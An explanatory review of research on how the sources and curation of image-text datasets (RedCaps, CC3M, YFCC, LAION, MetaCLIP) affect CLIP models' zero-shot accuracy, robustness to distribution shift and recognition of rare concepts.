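The model trained on CC3M does no better than random guessing at zero-shot classification of cars and countries. A likely cause is that CC3M's caption rewriting replaced car makes with general words and deleted many place names. A linear probe on the same model reached 25.2% on cars, so its features distinguish many cars that it can't name. RedCaps kept the names, but its model still scored only 3.1% zero-shot on cars, against 43.9% with a probe, so keeping names in captions doesn't guarantee that a model learns to use them.

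With probes, RedCaps' lead falls from 43 points to about 24 on food, and from 27 to 15 on pets. A probe doesn't use captions at test time, so the remaining lead must come from better image features for those subjects.

On ImageNet, which covers a wider range of objects, the two datasets were much closer. RedCaps scored 22.7% zero-shot and CC3M 20.7%, while linear probes gave 53.4% for RedCaps and 53.9% for CC3M. RedCaps had a clearer lead, 52.0% to 45.4%, when Desai and colleagues classified each image by the labels of the 20 most similar training images. Even ImageNet somewhat favors RedCaps, because more than 100 of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds. When the researchers retrained the whole network to outline objects in MS-COCO images, the results were almost identical, at 37.0 for RedCaps and 37.2 for CC3M.

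### Subject matter, style or labels

RedCaps differs from CC3M in its subjects, its caption style and its use of subreddit names, and the experiment changed all three at once. The prompts also differed. CC3M models received "a photo of a" followed by the class, while RedCaps models received "i took a picture" (from the subreddit r/itookapicture) and then "itap of a", where "itap" is that community's abbreviation for the same phrase.

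Subject matter is an obvious explanation for the results on pets. Pugs, samoyeds and Siamese cats are classes in the pets test, and each has its own subreddit in RedCaps. The scenes test, by contrast, covers 397 kinds of place, many of them ordinary interiors that few people would post.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers helps to separate these explanations. In *Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations*, Desai, Nickel and colleagues (2023) trained a small CLIP model on 15 million pairs from the Flickr collection YFCC100M, then trained it again on RedCaps with the same settings and the same prompts, taken from the original CLIP. With RedCaps, accuracy rose from 34.2% to 71.5% on food and from 21.0% to 72.7% on pets, but fell from 41.1% to 27.5% on scenes.

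Average accuracy over 16 tests rose from 31.1% to 37.1%, which Desai, Nickel and colleagues describe as a significant improvement. But RedCaps was better on only eight of the tests and worse on the other eight. Nearly all of the gain came from the food and pet tests, and the average over the other 14 rose by only about half a point. This fits the simpler explanation that RedCaps contains many pictures of food and pets. If Reddit captions were better training data in general, the gains should be spread across more of the tests.

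The same series of experiments suggests that prompts matter much less. Desai, Nickel and colleagues later changed some prompts to match the style of RedCaps, using "food :" followed by the name of a dish, for example. This raised accuracy on food by 2.0 points, left accuracy on pets unchanged and raised the average from 37.5% to 38.1%. The 2021 captioning models may depend more on the prompt, since they choose a class by how probable its caption is.

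Neither experiment isolates the effect of including subreddit names during training. Putting "pugs" in front of tens of thousands of captions turns them into something close to a labelled dataset, even if many of the captions only say that the dog is cute. Desai, Nickel and colleagues also added the names to captions, but only some of the time. Training one model with the names and another without them would show how much of the benefit comes from the captions that people wrote.

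The small CLIP model trained on RedCaps did poorly at zero-shot classification of subjects the dataset barely covers. It scored 50.2% on medical scans with two classes and 10.0% on the ten handwritten digits, about what random guessing would give. Desai, Nickel and colleagues attribute such scores to poor coverage in the training data. Yet linear probes on the same encoder reached 84.6% on the scans and 98.5% on the digits. The encoder had learned features useful for both tasks, but RedCaps had hardly any captions that could teach the model to match those features to the class names.

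### Which caption seems human

Desai and colleagues also compared their models' captions. They showed crowd workers 1,000 images, each with one caption from the RedCaps model and one from the CC3M model, and asked which caption a person had written. Three workers judged each image, and the majority chose the RedCaps model's caption for 63.3% of the images. In a second test, which compared the RedCaps model's captions with the real Reddit titles, workers chose the model's caption 41.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing.

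The images were posted in the first week of 2021 to the same subreddits that RedCaps drew from, so the RedCaps model had the advantage of familiar subjects. The instructions also told workers that titles might be questions, jokes or emotional remarks, that a person might call a pet "baby", and that "itap" meant "i took a picture". CC3M captions don't follow these conventions, and some contain obvious traces of CC3M's rewriting rules, such as "person , the dog , at the office".

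The study therefore measures how much a caption resembles a Reddit title, which is different from how well it describes the picture. Desai and colleagues found that workers liked witty remarks and specific details, such as "a building in singapore" where the CC3M model had written a garbled sentence about polished concrete. A worker who didn't recognise the building couldn't have known whether it was in Singapore. Workers rejected the RedCaps model's captions mostly for blatant errors, such as calling what seems to have been a rack of ribs "homemade pizza".

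### Changing the subreddit changes the caption

Because the subreddit name comes first in each training text, a user can choose one and let the model continue from there. Desai and colleagues did this with several names for the same picture. For a photo of a pug, the model wrote:

- "itap of my dog" for r/itookapicture
- "this absolute unit of a pug" for r/absoluteunits, a community for unusually large things
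- "i made a bed for my pug" for r/somethingimade

The subreddit name can also change what the caption is about. One seaside picture was captioned "sunset in venice, italy" with r/earthporn and "a cold beer on the beach" with r/food. But the name doesn't always determine the subject. With r/food, a picture of Saturn was captioned "the clearest image of saturn", which doesn't mention food.

Much of the detail that changes with the subreddit name is made up. Given a photo of an English breakfast and the name r/thriftstorehauls, where people show off second-hand bargains, the model wrote "i found this plate at goodwill for $5", though nothing in the photo could show the plate's price. For a photo of a motorway interchange, it gave three incompatible locations: China for r/amateurphotography, Taiwan for r/vintage and "between shelbyville and la" for r/pics.

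Sharma et al. had removed names from CC3M to prevent this kind of error. Desai and colleagues kept them, so their captions can name a particular place, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But their model also learned to add the kind of personal detail that Reddit users add, whether or not it has evidence for that detail.

### Later models trained on RedCaps

Desai, Nickel and colleagues used RedCaps as the only training data for MERU, a variant of CLIP that represents images and texts in a curved space. MERU places vague texts such as "so cute <3" near the centre of this space and specific ones further out, which suits captions that vary in how much they reveal. It was slightly better than an ordinary CLIP model trained on the same data in most comparisons. The largest version scored 80.6% on food and 80.0% on pets but only 33.0% on scenes, where the much smaller CLIP model trained on Flickr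 pictures had reached 41.1%. A larger model therefore didn't make up for what RedCaps lacks.

Other researchers have used only the captions. *StableRep* (2023) describes vision models trained on synthetic images generated from the captions in RedCaps or CC12M. Removing duplicate captions reduced RedCaps from 11.7 million to 10.5 million and CC12M from 10.0 million to 8.3 million, so Reddit users repeated themselves somewhat less than writers of alt-text did. A CLIP model trained on the synthetic RedCaps images was 2.7% less accurate than one trained on the real photographs. With the paper's new training method, models trained on synthetic images outperformed CLIP trained on real ones by 2.6%.

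RedCaps can also affect models that never train on it. *HYPE* (2024) retrained MERU on RedCaps, CC3M and CC12M, then used it to score the pairs in other image-text datasets as part of a filter for choosing which to keep. What Reddit users chose to photograph may therefore influence which pictures from the wider web end up in a training set. Researchers also still use RedCaps itself, and Hugging Face listed 8,546 downloads of it in a month in mid-2026.

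## Six data sources compared with the same training recipe

Three papers trained models under matched conditions to try to separate influences that were confounded in the comparison of RedCaps with CC3M. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, held the images fixed and changed what accompanied them. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, studied caption quality. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, kept the training recipe fixed and changed the data source. The models are tiny by current standards and their accuracies are now only of historical interest, but later researchers have tested several of the papers' conclusions on more data.

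### Effective robustness

Fang and Nguyen both studied distribution shift, a difference between two sets of data on which people use or test the same model. Their reference was the ImageNet test set, and they compared it mainly with four variants:

- ImageNet-V2, new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure
- ImageNet-R, renditions such as paintings and sculptures of 200 ImageNet classes
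- ImageNet-Sketch, black-and-white sketches
- ObjectNet, objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, which shares 113 classes with ImageNet

Comparing raw accuracy on sketches would be misleading, because a model that is better at ImageNet is usually better at sketches too. Both papers use a measure from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) that allows for this. Take many models trained on ImageNet and plot each one's accuracy on the shifted test against its accuracy on ImageNet. If the axes use a scale that stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, such as the logit ln(a / (1 − a)) of an accuracy a, the points fall close to a straight line. This line gives a function β that predicts shifted accuracy from ImageNet accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is its accuracy beyond that prediction:

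effective robustness(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f))

For example, most models that score 75% on ImageNet lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, so the line predicts 63%. OpenAI's CLIP models lose only about 6 points, so one with the same ImageNet score would reach 69%. Its effective robustness would be 6 points, the difference between 69% and the predicted 63%.

Training on a random part of the same data lowers both accuracies but leaves the model on the same line, while training on different data can put it on another line. Researchers can therefore compare sources by their lines without first making the datasets equally large. More data doesn't guarantee a better line. In the 2020 paper, most of the models well above the line had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, but other models with extra data showed no gain.

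### The same images, with and without captions

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in the number and source of its training images, its use of captions and its training loss, any of which might have made it more robust. To test the effect of the captions separately, Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. About 94% of the texts name the object in the image's ImageNet label. They trained a CLIP model on the images and texts, and an ordinary classifier with the same image encoder on the same images and their labels. The two kinds of model were roughly equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

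Fang and colleagues then tried to get CLIP's robustness without a language model. They took the 15 million images with English titles or descriptions from the Flickr collection YFCC and trained an encoder on the images alone, using SimCLR, a method that learns to match two altered copies of the same picture. To turn the encoder into a classifier, they searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names and kept the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one class. This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the YFCC captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness. Changing the prompts or using other contrastive losses made no real difference. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its training distribution.

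YFCC and ImageNet-Captions both consist of Flickr pictures, yet models trained on YFCC were more robust. We therefore can't predict much about a model's behavior just from knowing that its images came from Flickr. ImageNet's builders picked Flickr images to illustrate a list of classes, while images in the part of YFCC used here only had to come with English text.

The claim that captions contribute "little to no robustness" is probably too strong. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison between CLIP and ordinary classifiers on controlled mixtures of photographs and artwork. Both became more robust as the mixture became more varied, but CLIP was consistently more robust, which the researchers suggest may be due to its richer captions.

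### How much a caption is worth

Santurkar and colleagues tested how useful a model's image features are for other tasks, rather than how robust the model is. They compared CLIP with SimCLR, using the same images, image encoder and image alterations for both, and ran linear probes on 12 other datasets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent after training on 100,000 images. BLIP is a model that writes captions.

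| Images from | Images only (SimCLR) | CLIP, original captions | CLIP, one BLIP caption per image | CLIP, five BLIP captions per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC3M | 55.9 | 53.1 | 53.7 | 57.8 |
| YFCC | 55.5 | 34.7 | 54.8 | 58.8 |

The YFCC and CC3M images are about equally useful without their captions. With the original captions, however, CLIP does 18 points worse when trained on YFCC than on CC3M, and new captions for the same YFCC images remove the gap. YFCC's captions come from Flickr users, who seldom describe what their photos show and whose wording varies widely. Google had already filtered CC3M's captions, so replacing each with a single BLIP caption barely helped.

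Captions that people wrote specifically for MS-COCO worked even better. Santurkar and colleagues estimate that one MS-COCO pair was as useful as two from CC3M or five from YFCC. Larger datasets can compensate for poor captions. CLIP overtook the image-only method at around 200,000 pairs for CC3M and 500,000 for YFCC, and the image-only method didn't catch up when given more images.

These results are compatible with those of Fang and colleagues, because better captions can make a model learn faster, and so move it up its line, without moving it to a different line. Developers may still have reason to keep the original text. In *HQ-CLIP* (2025), a blend of original and model-enriched captions averaged 39.9% over 38 tests, compared with 36.8% and 36.9% at the two ends of the range of blends.

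### No source won everywhere

Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six sources. They used the same code and default settings for each, usually with 16 passes through the data, and kept most training sets to 15 million pairs or fewer. They varied the number of pairs and passes to get models of different accuracy, which gave them a line for each source.

| Dataset | Source | Pairs available (millions) | Shifted tests on which it led |
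| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 | none |
| LAION (random sample) | Common Crawl | 15.5 | renditions, with two others |
| CC12M | unspecified web pages | 9.6 | renditions, with two others |
| RedCaps | Reddit | 11.9 | ObjectNet |
| WIT (English only) | Wikipedia | 5.0 | none |
| Shutterstock | a stock-image agency | 15.5 | sketches; renditions, with two others |

On ImageNet-V2, which consists of ordinary photographs much like ImageNet's, models from all six sources fell on the same line. On the other tests, robustness depended on the source. RedCaps models were the most robust on ObjectNet and Shutterstock models on sketches, while LAION, CC12M and Shutterstock models did much better than the rest on renditions.

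The contents of the sources suggest why. Random samples from Shutterstock include captions such as "Vector hand-drawn eucalyptus plant isolated on a white background", so its models were trained on plenty of drawings. The RedCaps team chose communities that mostly post photographs, and people who photograph their own belongings may produce the odd angles and cluttered backgrounds that ObjectNet tests. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test these explanations. They point out that careful curation didn't guarantee robustness, since Wikipedia's captions weren't necessarily better than those from sources with minimal filtering.

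The sources also differed in how quickly errors fell as the researchers added pairs. LAION and CC12M had similar lines on all four tests but behaved differently when the training sets were small. A line shows how accuracy on two tests is related, but not how many pairs a model needs to reach a given point on it.

### Mixing two sources

Nguyen and colleagues found that mixing two sources produced a model whose robustness fell between those of models trained on each source alone. When they trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, the model's line lay between the lines for the two sources, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pairs from the two sources gave nearly the same line as the equal mixture of 15 million. They also combined 2.7 million pairs from each of the six sources. On each shifted test, the resulting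 model was less robust than one trained on only the best source for that test, an effect they call dilution.

When the outputs of two models, each trained on a different source, were averaged, the combined predictions fell on the same line as a single model trained on both sources. A developer who has a model for each source can therefore estimate a mixture's line without training on the mixture.

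Dilution is less of a problem than it sounds, because the six-source mixture was compared with the best single source on each test, and no source was best on all of them. Someone who expects both sketches and oddly angled photographs might reasonably prefer the mixture. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) makes this dependence on expected use explicit by defining the best mixture as the one that minimises loss on a target distribution. The developer must first decide how much weight each kind of data has in that target.

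### Why a mixture falls in between

To explain the straight lines and the dilution, Nguyen and colleagues analyse a much simpler problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each example is a list of d numbers, x = yθ + noise. The direction θ separates the classes, and ρ is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Each training source has its own θ. The two test sets, one representing ImageNet and the other a shifted version of it, have directions θ₁ and θ₂ and signal strengths ρ₁ and ρ₂.

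The simplest way to train a classifier here is to average yx over the training examples, which gives a noisy estimate of θ. The classifier then predicts +1 if a new example points the same way as this estimate, and −1 otherwise. With many dimensions, the noise in its score is approximately normal, so its accuracy on the first test set is

Acc₁ = Φ(K ρ₁ cos(θ₁,θ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. K depends on the amount of training data, its noise and the training algorithm, but not on the test set. The same formula holds for the second test set, so applying the inverse of Φ to both accuracies and dividing makes K cancel:

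slope = Φ⁻¹(Acc₂) / Φ⁻¹(Acc₁) = cos(θ₂,θ)ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁,θ)ρ₁)

This is the paper's first theorem. More data or a better algorithm raises K and moves a model along its line, but only a different training direction θ changes the slope. If the shifted test is harder, a slope closer to 1 means a more robust model.

When a developer mixes two sources, the training direction becomes the average of the two sources' directions, weighted by the number of examples from each. As the proportions change, the numerator and denominator of the slope formula (after cancelling the length of θ) each change linearly. If the denominator stays positive, their ratio can only rise or only fall, so the mixture's slope must lie between the slopes of the two sources. This is the second theorem.

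Suppose ρ₁ and ρ₂ are equal, the ImageNet direction is at 0° and the shifted direction is at 50°. A source at 0° has a slope of cos 50° / cos 0° = 0.64, and a source at 20° has a slope of cos 30° / cos 20° = 0.92. If their signals are equally strong, an equal mixture is at 10° and has a slope of cos 40° / cos 10° = 0.78. Models that score 84% on the first test would then score 74%, 82% and 78% on the shifted test, respectively.

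The comparison changes if the developer adds the second source instead of replacing part of the first. In the paper's formula, K grows with the square root of the number of training examples. If K and ρ₂ are both 1 for a model trained on the 20° source alone, that model scores 81% on the shifted test. Pooling the 20° source with an equal amount of data from the 0° source raises K to about 1.39 and shifted accuracy to 86%. The pooled model has a lower slope but scores higher on both tests. Developers with a fixed training budget should therefore consider dilution when choosing sources, but it is a poor reason to refuse extra data.

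### Filtering with a robust model

The third theorem concerns filters. Nguyen and colleagues keep the two-class setting and assume that the noise is normal and equally strong in every direction. They also assume an existing model with a better slope than training on the unfiltered data would give, though no greater than 1. This model scores each training example by how well the example and its label agree with the model's direction. The filter keeps each example with a probability that never falls as the score rises. The probability must also increase somewhere, since removing examples regardless of score would change nothing on average.

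Under these assumptions, the average model trained on the filtered data has a better slope than one trained on all the data, but its slope is no better than that of the model used as the filter. The proof builds on the result about mixing, because filtering has the same effect as mixing some of the filter model's direction into the data. It increases the average example's component along that direction and leaves the average unchanged in every perpendicular direction.

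The theorem may explain why LAION worked well even though its makers filtered Common Crawl with OpenAI's CLIP, dropping pairs with a similarity below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues say it isn't a full justification, because nobody had shown that OpenAI's CLIP was more robust than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl would be. The theorem also doesn't account for rare subjects or minority languages, so it can't predict what audits of CLIP filters have found in real web data.

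### Has dilution held with more data?

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs, about 27 times the usual limit in the six-source experiments. Nguyen and colleagues cited three earlier findings in response to the objection that their models were too small. The original CLIP paper found regular trends in performance as compute increased. The developers of OpenCLIP, whose code Nguyen and colleagues used, found that models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer followed the same robustness trend as OpenAI's. Earlier experiments also found that even models trained on a random 1% of a dataset stayed on that dataset's robustness trend line.

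These replies are good evidence that a source's line doesn't depend much on the number of pairs drawn from it. They are weaker evidence about mixing, because a large model might learn something from two sources together that a small model can't.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, extended the mixing experiments to 57 million pairs. They trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions and found that at least 7.9% of LAION's images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's. On most rendition tests, CLIP models trained only on LAION's photographs were about 0.4 times as accurate as models trained on the same number of ordinary LAION pairs. This ratio was stable from 4 million to 57 million pairs, which supports drawing conclusions from small-scale experiments. The drop in accuracy also suggests that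 the lead of LAION-trained models on renditions came largely from the renditions in their training data.

When they mixed photographs with renditions, effective robustness was again between that of the two sources. But mixing did very little harm to accuracy on photographs. Replacing 13 million of the 57 million photographs with renditions raised average accuracy on renditions from 22.0% to 40.5%, and accuracy on photographs from 36.9% to 37.3%. On tests with misplaced images removed, the same replacement lowered accuracy on photographs by 0.8 points. The paper gives the best ratio of renditions to photographs as between 1:3 and 1:1 in the text, but between 1:1 and 3:1 beside the chart.

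A mixture can even improve accuracy on a style it doesn't contain. Kempf and colleagues added clip art, paintings and other non-photographic images, but no sketches, to a set of captioned photographs while keeping the training set a comparable size. Accuracy on sketches rose from 19.5% to 30.1%. Some additions lowered accuracy slightly, and a model that had also trained on sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3%. The result shows a benefit of variety that a developer worried about dilution could overlook. It doesn't contradict the dilution theorem, because Kempf and colleagues didn't train a model on each added style alone.

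In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) report the clearest case of a mixture outperforming both of its parts. They filtered 128 million pairs from Common Crawl twice, once with the original captions and once after translating the captions into English, to make two training sets. In the longer training runs, the set with original captions gave 41.4% accuracy on ImageNet and 34.0% on the shifted tests, and the translated set gave 42.7% and 34.7%. Combining the sets gave 45.6% and 36.9% with the same number of training steps. The combined model may still follow a similar line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on the shifted tests, only further up it. About two-thirds of the images were also common to both sets, so the sets differed much less than Flickr and Common Crawl do.

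The evidence is less direct at the scale of billions of pairs. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) finds that DFN is consistently the best of three datasets with 1.4 billion pairs each. This supports the view that the choice of data still matters in large datasets, but the study doesn't test mixtures of them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests four already trained CLIP models with the same architecture and finds that the one trained on several combined sources was the most robust to corrupted images. The models didn't share a training recipe, however, so the sources may not explain the difference.

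Researchers have also tried to calculate good mixtures. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fits formulas that predict a model's loss from the share of each source, for language, vision and multimodal models, and reports that they extrapolate to larger models. But *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), which studies text models, argues that small mixing experiments fail to carry over to large ones because the data repeat more often in one than in the other. A source like English WIT, with 5 million pairs, would repeat far more often in a modern training run than in the 2022 experiments. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a finding that none of the usual methods for choosing proportions, mostly developed for text, consistently beats sampling every source equally. That makes it harder to follow the advice of Nguyen and colleagues to take more pairs from the better sources.

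A mixture's effective robustness also fell between that of its sources in the one larger experiment that measured this directly, which used tens of millions of image-text pairs. There is less support in later work for the broader advice against combining sources. None of these later studies repeats the six-source comparison with hundreds of millions of pairs.

### ImageNet as the yardstick

All four shifted tests in the six-source comparison use ImageNet's classes, and the robustness measure uses ImageNet accuracy as its baseline. Nguyen and colleagues chose these tests because earlier work had evaluated many models on them, and because models that do well on them also tend to do better on unrelated shifts. They recommend using several robustness tests because their sources ranked differently on each.

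Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, object to using ImageNet as the only reference test. A model trained on Flickr pictures is at a disadvantage on ImageNet, so the line predicts a low score on the shifted test, and the model looks robust when it beats that prediction. They made a reference test from YFCC, and when they used it instead, the models trained on ImageNet mostly looked more robust on ImageNet-V2.

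They solve this by predicting accuracy under distribution shift from two reference tests, one for each training source, fitting a plane instead of a line. The table gives average effective robustness, in percentage points, for two separate comparisons.

| Comparison | Training data | ImageNet as the only reference | Two references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
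| | both, in various proportions | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | both, in various proportions | 3.32 | 0.16 |
| | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

When ImageNet is the only reference, the mixtures fall between their individual sources, as dilution predicts. There is almost no difference between the sources when two references are used, so mixing them can dilute very little.

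This is a serious problem for the claim that some sources produce inherently more robust models, but it matters less to someone choosing data for a particular use. Shi and colleagues took their second reference test from LAION, which contains many renditions, so the test probably measures in part how well a model recognises drawings. That skill helps explain why LAION models do well on sketches and paintings, but the explanation doesn't make them any worse at recognising such images.

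WIT was not the best source on any of the four tests, but it was also by far the smallest. Its captions include "Monte Cimone" and "An 1862 greenback five-dollar bill", and recognising a particular mountain or banknote does little to raise a model's score on tests built from ImageNet's classes.

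## How often a concept appears and how well models recognise it

Models trained on RedCaps did well on pets and food, probably because Reddit users post so many pictures of both. If that explanation holds more generally, a source affects what a model can recognise largely through how many examples of each thing it supplies. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted the image-text pairs in which each of thousands of things, which they call concepts, appears in training data. They then compared these counts, the concepts' frequencies, with the performance of the trained models.

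### Counting concepts in captions and images

Udandarao and colleagues took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets for classifying images, matching images with captions and generating images from text. The concepts were class names in the classification sets and nouns from the captions and prompts in the others. They counted how often each concept appears in CC3M, CC12M, 15 million image-text pairs from YFCC, LAION-400M and LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION selected for attractive images.

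The researchers first searched the captions, using software that reduced each word to its dictionary form so that "dogs" counted as "dog". For a concept of several words, they took every caption that contained all the words in any position, so a search for "hot dog" would also find a caption about a dog on a hot day. They then used an image-tagging model, RAM++, to tag the concepts in each image. An image-caption pair counted towards a concept's frequency only if both the caption and the image matched.

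In YFCC, the caption and image shared no concept in 36% of pairs, compared with about 17% in CC3M and CC12M and 5% in LAION-400M, whose makers had already dropped pairs with low CLIP scores. The tagging model may miss rare things more often than common ones, but the main result doesn't depend on its tags, since Udandarao and colleagues found the same trend when they counted concepts from captions alone.

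### A fixed gain for each tenfold increase

They compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. Average accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀(frequency)

The number of points gained with each tenfold increase in frequency is b. The same pattern appeared for different model architectures and for retrieval. Image generators also scored higher on more frequent concepts.

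Suppose accuracy on a concept rises by 10 points each time the number of image-text pairs showing it grows tenfold. Going from 100 pairs to 1,000 then takes 900 new pairs, while the same gain from 100,000 to 1,000,000 takes 900,000. An extra pair therefore raises accuracy far more for a rare concept, but web crawls seldom supply such pairs. More than two-thirds of the concepts studied had almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the datasets. Collecting ten times as much data from the same source doesn't close the gap between rare and common concepts, because it adds 10 points for both, at least until accuracy on the common ones approaches 100%.

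Udandarao and colleagues also built a test, Let It Wag!, from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tried scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since a tropical kingbird looks a lot like other kingbirds.

### Things rare in one dataset are usually rare in the others

The table gives the correlations between concept frequencies in four of the datasets.

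| | CC12M | YFCC | LAION-400M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC3M | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| CC12M | | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| YFCC | | | 0.76 |

These correlations can't all have been calculated from the same list of concepts. If CC3M correlates with YFCC at 0.96 and CC12M correlates with YFCC at 0.97, then CC3M and CC12M must correlate with each other at 0.84 or more, even allowing for rounding, but the paper reports 0.79. Udandarao and colleagues may have used a different subset of concepts for each comparison.

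Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, also found independently that large image-text datasets have similar class distributions. Replacing one broad web crawl with another is therefore unlikely to change much about which things are rare, though the frequency of single words can still differ a lot, as it does for "jellyfish" and "Chevrolet" between CC3M and CC12M. Neither comparison included RedCaps, which draws on hand-picked communities and might well match the other datasets less closely.

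Wen and colleagues found one partial exception, MetaCLIP, whose makers changed the frequencies on purpose.

### Capping common entries

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, tried to reconstruct how OpenAI had chosen CLIP's training pairs. OpenAI had published little beyond the 500,000 queries and the limit of 20,000 pairs per query. Their version, MetaCLIP, uses a list of 500,000 entries taken from WordNet (a dictionary database) and English Wikipedia, and has three steps:

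1. Find every entry that occurs in each caption, and drop captions that contain none.
2. Count the matches, n, for each entry.
3. Select each match with probability min(1, t/n), where t is the cap, and keep every pair that has at least one selected match.

With t = 20,000, an entry with 1,000,000 matches keeps about 20,000 of them, or 2%. An entry with 5,000 matches keeps them all. The ratio between the two falls from 200:1 to 4:1. If the log-linear formula applied exactly, with b again at 10 points, the gap in accuracy would shrink from 23 points to 6.

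The 2% is a minimum, because a caption matches 3.5 entries on average and stays if it is selected for any one of them. If it also matches an entry that has 100,000 matches, its chance of staying is 1 − 0.98 × 0.80, or about 22%. A caption always stays if any entry it matches has fewer matches than the cap. Xu and colleagues write that the cap leaves only 20,000 of the 54 million texts containing "photo", but their algorithm must leave more, because it also keeps texts containing "photo" that are selected for other entries. They show "photo of antique silver top break revolver" as one of the captions kept.

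*Demystifying CLIP Data* matched 1.6 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl to a list of words and phrases, and capped the number of pairs kept for each entry. Only 16,000 entries were above the cap, but they accounted for about 95% of all matches. Another 114,000 entries had no matches, so a cap could not help a model learn them.

### What the cap does to accuracy

Xu and colleagues trained the same small CLIP model on several versions of the data. Each run processed 12.8 billion pairs, counting repeats.

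| English pairs from Common Crawl | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| 400 million, chosen at random | 57.4 |
| 400 million that match an entry, no cap | 60.8 |
| all 1.6 billion that match an entry, no cap | 61.9 |
| 400 million that match an entry, capped at 20,000 | 65.5 |

OpenAI's own data gave 63.4%. The capped set beat the full pool of 1.6 billion pairs, even though it is a subset a quarter of the size. This is partly because the length of training is fixed, so a model passes through the capped set 32 times but the full pool only 8 times. For a rare entry with 5,000 examples, the model therefore processes a total of 160,000 examples, counting repeats, instead of 40,000.

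Compared with the full pool, the cap raised accuracy on bird species from 50.8% to 63.4% and on pets from 83.1% to 88.7%, but lowered it on cars from 77.0% to 70.7% and on scenes from 65.8% to 63.0%. The average over 26 tests rose by only 1.6 points. The exact cap seems to matter little, as caps of 15,000 and 35,000 gave almost the same ImageNet accuracy as 20,000.

The gain may come from better captions as well as balanced frequencies. Common entries such as "photo" and "image" bring in many captions that describe nothing, and the cap removes most of these. When annotators rated how well text and image matched in 100 pairs from each set, the average on a five-point scale was 4.41 with the cap and 3.72 without it. The experiment can't separate the effect of better captions from that of better balance.

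A second comparison suggests that balance matters for specialised subjects. Xu and colleagues made two sets from a larger pool, one of 1 billion pairs with a cap of 20,000 and one of 2.5 billion pairs with a cap of 170,000. When they trained a larger model on each set, the average scores were about the same (70.2% and 69.8%). The model trained with the lower cap was better at recognising birds (83.1% against 80.1%) and aircraft (48.9% against 44.6%), while the one trained with the higher cap was better at recognising cars.

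### The list of entries is a choice too

MetaCLIP selects image-text pairs by matching captions against a list of entries instead of using a trained model, which Xu and colleagues present as a way to avoid the biases of model-based filters. However, someone still has to choose the entries. They include words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and the titles of Wikipedia's most viewed articles, so the interests of its editors and readers help determine which captions stay. The first step removed about half of the English captions because they contained no entry from the list.

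Xu and colleagues also tried a list of the 500,000 most common terms in the captions, but it worked worse, partly because it included misspellings and other poor text. When they added capitalised versions of the WordNet entries, ImageNet accuracy fell, possibly because the class names in that test are mostly lower-case.

Each name on the list has its own cap, so an object with several names can end up with several times as many pairs as an object with only one name. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) addresses this problem when counting how often concepts appear, by asking a chatbot for synonyms of each concept and adding up the captions that use any of them.

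### A separate cap for each language

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the method beyond English in *MetaCLIP 2*. They drew on Wikipedia text in 329 languages and made a separate list for each one, partly because the same string can mean different things in different languages ("mit" is German for "with"). They also gave each language its own cap, because a cap suited to English would be too high for a language with few captions, where even common words might never reach it. They set each cap so that rare entries supply 6% of the matches, as in the English data.

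With a small model and a fixed number of training pairs, ImageNet accuracy was 67.5% for English data alone, 61.1% for all languages with the English cap, and 64.7% for all languages with separate caps. On a version of ImageNet translated into 280 languages, accuracy was 31.5% with either kind of cap. So separate caps mostly helped English, perhaps because they stopped common words in other languages from taking up so much of the training.

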